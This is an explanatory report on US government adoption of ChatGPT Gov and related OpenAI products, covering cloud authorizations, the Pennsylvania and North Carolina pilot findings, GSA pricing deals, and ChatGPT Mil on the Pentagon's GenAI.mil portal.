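OpenAI turned to a second cloud company for more sensitive work. On 25 June 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT models had FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work. The models run on Bedrock, Amazon's counterpart to Azure OpenAI. OpenAI also offers Codex there.

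In late November 2026, OpenAI summarized its authorizations in a table on its government page. The hosted versions of ChatGPT and the API had FedRAMP Low and Moderate, but not High or IL5. The API and Codex in AWS GovCloud had all four authorizations. ChatGPT Gov did not appear in the table, although OpenAI still recommended it on the same page for "sensitive workloads".

FedRAMP does not certify private deployments, so that omission makes sense if it treats each agency's copy as one. The AWS entries are based on reviews of services that run inside Amazon's authorized cloud.

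An agency can still approve ChatGPT Gov for a High system despite the missing entry. ChatGPT Gov was still the only ready-made ChatGPT application listed on OpenAI's page for agencies that needed a cloud authorized at High or IL5. The GovCloud products were a coding agent and an API that an agency could use to build its own chatbot.

Adopting a product may take time even when it runs on a cloud with IL5 approval. On 31 August 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its approved AI tools for unclassified work after "months of security testing". That product was not necessarily ChatGPT Gov.

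### The plan for classified clouds

At launch, OpenAI was considering offering ChatGPT Gov in Azure's classified regions, and one of the main requirements for doing so was soon met. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), a Microsoft post from April, reports that DISA authorized Azure OpenAI Service for the Secret cloud in early February. The service had also been authorized for the Top Secret cloud earlier that year.

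An agency could in principle have inherited those approvals for a classified copy of ChatGPT Gov, as it could in Azure Government. But Phillips did not mention ChatGPT Gov, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a classified version since. OpenAI may have dropped the idea, or a customer may be using one without publicity.

In March 2026, *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reported that OpenAI had reached an agreement for classified work with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The agreement was separate from the plan OpenAI had raised for ChatGPT Gov.

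## Who used ChatGPT in government, and what they reported

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, it named four government users. Three had ChatGPT Enterprise, and the fourth had ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller groups. Their experience shows how public employees use the chatbot, but not what it is like to host it.

OpenAI wrote that staff at the Air Force Research Laboratory used ChatGPT Enterprise for administration, including finding internal resources, writing basic code and supporting education about AI. OpenAI did not mention any work on weapons or other military technology.

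Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and also does a lot of civilian science, used ChatGPT Enterprise for research. Its Bioscience Division was separately studying how scientists could use models such as GPT-4o safely in a laboratory, but OpenAI gave no results from that study.

Minnesota's Enterprise Translations Office used ChatGPT Team to translate material for residents who speak other languages. OpenAI said this made translations faster and more accurate and significantly cut costs, but it gave no figures and did not say who had checked the accuracy. Accuracy matters here because many of the readers can't check a translated notice against the English original.

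USAID had been the first federal agency to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but OpenAI did not list it in the launch post.

### The usage totals

OpenAI also said more than 90,000 people at more than 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had sent over 18 million messages on ChatGPT. According to GovCIO Media, the count started at the beginning of 2024, so it covered about 13 months. On average, each user sent about 200 messages, or roughly 15 a month, and each agency had about 26 users.

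An average of fifteen messages a month is light use for an office tool, but a small group of users could have sent most of the messages. If a tenth of the users had sent 90 percent of them, each would have sent about 140 a month, and the other 81,000 people would have sent about 22 each over the whole period. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of messages among users.

The number of users also seems inconsistent with an earlier one. In August 2024, OpenAI reported nearly 100,000 government users of consumer ChatGPT alone, but five months later it gave a lower number for ChatGPT as a whole. The company may have changed how it identified government users, for instance by counting only accounts with a government email address, which would miss staff who signed up with a personal one. Without knowing the method, readers can't tell from the two figures whether government use was growing.

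### Pennsylvania's year-long pilot

Pennsylvania published far more about its experience than OpenAI did about the other three. The state announced a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise in January 2024, and by March 2025 it had given the software to 175 employees at 14 agencies, according to the state's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

The participants were volunteers. The state emailed everyone in its Office of Administration and picked the first group by hand to cover a range of jobs. Fifty-six people in that group gave feedback between March and May 2024. Four more groups, which included staff from other agencies, started in August or later, and 80 of their members gave feedback. Participants tended to be aged 35 to 54 and have a postgraduate degree, and 48 percent had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI ran some of the training, and Carnegie Mellon University's Block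 Center for Technology and Society advised the state.

Participants filled in a survey every other week for about eight weeks and could join weekly focus groups. The state collected 599 survey responses, including those to an exit survey in March 2025.

Writing made up 36 percent of the uses participants reported, research and learning about new topics 27 percent, summarizing 13 percent, and coding, spreadsheets and other technical tasks 8 percent. In one project, staff used ChatGPT to help consolidate the 93 IT policies that the state's contractors had to follow, which ran to more than 500 pages, into 34. A personnel specialist built a custom GPT that could search 3,600 position descriptions to help answer questions about classifying jobs.

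Participants also named writing, brainstorming and summarizing most often as tasks on which ChatGPT fell short. One participant asked for court cases on particular legal questions and found that the cases either did not exist or did not contain the law ChatGPT described. This person wrote that its answers on legal issues were "almost never correct". Another found that ChatGPT had invented the number of years of experience a lawyer needed to qualify for a job.

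Participants also used ChatGPT for fewer tasks than they had expected. At the start, they predicted an average of six, but they later reported half as many. In the exit survey, 30 percent were "superusers" who consistently used it for many kinds of work, 48 percent used it only as needed, and 18 percent used it for one or two particular tasks. Only 4 percent said they had never used it or had stopped, but the state thought the real share was probably higher because people who gave up may have ignored the surveys.

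Even so, 85 percent described their experience as somewhat or very positive.

### How 105 minutes became 95

In the January 2025 launch post, OpenAI said ChatGPT had saved Pennsylvania's participants about 105 minutes a day on the days they used it. The state's final report gave 95 minutes, and OpenAI used that number from then on. Neither OpenAI nor the state appears to have explained the change. The numbers most likely differ because OpenAI published its first one while the later groups were still taking part, and the 95 minutes comes from the exit survey two months afterward.

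In the exit survey, participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for an average of 35 minutes a day and that it saved them 95 minutes. Both figures are rough because the state did not time their work. The state also did not say whether participants had already subtracted the 35 minutes from the time saved. If they hadn't, the net saving was an hour a day.

The 95-minute saving applies only to days when employees used ChatGPT. Pennsylvania kept a version of this qualification in a later summary of its AI work, but Governor Josh Shapiro omitted it. He said the tool saved employees about 95 minutes every day, or eight hours a week, according to StateScoop. That is right only for someone who used ChatGPT on all five working days. An employee who used it on two days would have saved a little over three hours, and nearly half of the participants were occasional users.

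The pilot's lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Someone who says a memo took 20 minutes instead of two hours is guessing about the two hours, and volunteers who enjoyed using the chatbot may overestimate them. The estimates also don't show what happened to the saved time. An agency gains little if an employee writes a memo faster but a supervisor spends longer correcting it.

The state warned that its volunteers did not represent the wider workforce and that their experience did not predict how other employees would fare. Because it was already adding people to the pilot in stages, it could easily have included a comparison. For example, it could have randomly chosen which volunteers started first, then compared how many position descriptions or contracts each group finished before the second group started.

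The surveys are better evidence about which tasks suited the tool and where it failed than about the 95-minute figure, which no one checked. Employees could check some of the tool's answers, for example by looking up a court case and not finding it.

The state barred pilot participants from entering any sensitive information, including residents' personal details, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot for Commonwealth Employees*. The pilot therefore did not test the kind of work for which OpenAI built ChatGPT Gov. Some participants held back because they were unsure what they could upload, even though the state had guidance and contract terms that covered this. An agency that hosted the tool itself might be able to permit more, but it would still have to tell its staff clearly what the limits were.

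### North Carolina's smaller pilot

North Carolina's Department of State Treasurer ran a similar trial with 36 employees from March to June 2025. According to the department's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), participants estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end. One said that comparing audits took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The treasurer, Brad Briner, said the pilot had identified millions of dollars in unclaimed property, though the department did not say how much had reached its owners.

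North Carolina's results only weakly support Pennsylvania's findings. The department collected only 38 surveys, about one per person, and also had no comparison group. North Carolina Central University, which analyzed the data, acknowledged Pennsylvania's pilot as a model, but the two reports overlap more than they should. Both say that 85 percent of participants had a positive experience, 48 percent were occasional users and 4 percent were nonusers. Those matches could be coincidence, but both reports also quote a participant as saying that ChatGPT "made the final product more fitting for the target audience". Pennsylvania published a longer version of that remark four months earlier, so North Carolina's team probably left it in by mistake when adapting Pennsylvania's report.

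### From one dollar to paying by use

OpenAI cited both pilots when it announced its largest offer to the federal government in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), published on 6 August. OpenAI and GSA offered ChatGPT Enterprise to executive branch agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The offer also included training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models and features. The consultancies Slalom and Boston Consulting Group would help agencies deploy it.

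The offer did not cover ChatGPT Gov. An agency that wanted to host its own copy would presumably have had to negotiate a license with OpenAI and pay Microsoft for computing, while other agencies could get the hosted product for a dollar. ChatGPT Gov kept one advantage until April 2026, when ChatGPT Enterprise received its FedRAMP Moderate authorization.

The Department of Health and Human Services was among the agencies that bought through OneGov, GSA's program for discounted technology. All of the department's staff had access to several GPT-5.6 models by late July 2026, according to a source who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to the 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

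The $1 price lasted until the end of September 2026. According to GSA, the agreement that replaced it runs for 27 months from 1 October, and agencies pay half the usual price for the tokens their staff use. They pay no access fee and make no minimum commitment. State, local and tribal governments, Congress and the federal courts can also use the agreement. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user.

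Under the old terms, an agency paid one dollar however much its staff used ChatGPT. Now an office that has ChatGPT summarize thousands of long case files will pay for that use. That gives managers a reason to find out which uses are worth paying for, which neither state pilot could show. The new pricing may also discourage staff from experimenting, even though new users in Pennsylvania needed time to learn what the tool was good for.

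When it announced the new terms, OpenAI said that more than 1 million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the agreement would extend access to about 23 million people. These figures count people who could use ChatGPT, whereas the 90,000 users in the launch post had sent messages, so the difference between them doesn't show how much use grew.

### ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

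The Defense Department instead offers AI tools through its own portal, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's public-sector arm, OpenAI for Government, announced that it would add a custom version of ChatGPT to the portal for unclassified work. OpenAI for Government already had a 2025 contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) listed intended uses such as summarizing policy documents, reviewing contracts and drafting internal reports.

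In June, OpenAI expected the product to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It went live as ChatGPT Mil on 31 August, the same day as a version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A former defense official told Tucker the preparation was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

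ChatGPT Mil is approved for IL5 data. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that at launch it offered chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs. It ran on GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra due soon. Staff could use it to fill in travel forms or keep the files from a months-long project in one place. One defense official told Tucker they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

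OpenAI said that ChatGPT Mil runs in "authorized government cloud infrastructure", but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have named the cloud company. It could be Microsoft or Amazon, since both had IL5 approval to run OpenAI's models by August. Like ChatGPT Gov, ChatGPT Mil keeps data in a government environment, and the two share several features. But OpenAI called ChatGPT Mil a custom product, and nobody involved seems to have described it as an installation of ChatGPT Gov.

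The portal as a whole had reached more than 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel by the time ChatGPT Mil arrived, according to MeriTalk. By late September it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Those totals include Gemini and Grok, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published ChatGPT's share. Some staff may also have used the portal because they were told to. When it opened, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that he expected every one of them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

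### No confirmed installation of ChatGPT Gov

No agency appears to have said publicly that it runs ChatGPT Gov. A federal agency would most likely disclose it in the inventory of AI uses that most agencies must publish. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They often named the product. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) found 102 uses involving a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 involving Anthropic's Claude, but did not mention ChatGPT Gov.

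The inventory could easily miss an installation, though. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. State and local police do not report to it. Defense and law enforcement were among the customers OpenAI expected to benefit most from ChatGPT Gov.

The entries can also be ambiguous about which version of ChatGPT an agency used. Agencies report common commercial products on a simpler form. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, lists the name of each product and a rough number of users, such as 1 to 100 people drafting documents with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The form had no column for who hosts the software, so an agency with its own copy of ChatGPT Gov might have written only "ChatGPT".

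A search for "ChatGPT" can also return entries where the agency reported no AI use. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) has "ChatGPT, Gemini" beside the entry for drafting documents, but the agency, a small tribunal for workplace safety disputes, answered that it did not use AI for that purpose. The names seem to be examples printed on the form.

Federal use of chatbots in general is much better documented than use of ChatGPT Gov. FedScoop reported that, according to a White House budget official, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025. OpenAI has publicized its agreements with the Pentagon and the GSA, but it does not appear to have named any ChatGPT Gov customers. Some customers may prefer secrecy, but if many agencies had installed it, at least one would probably have said so by now.
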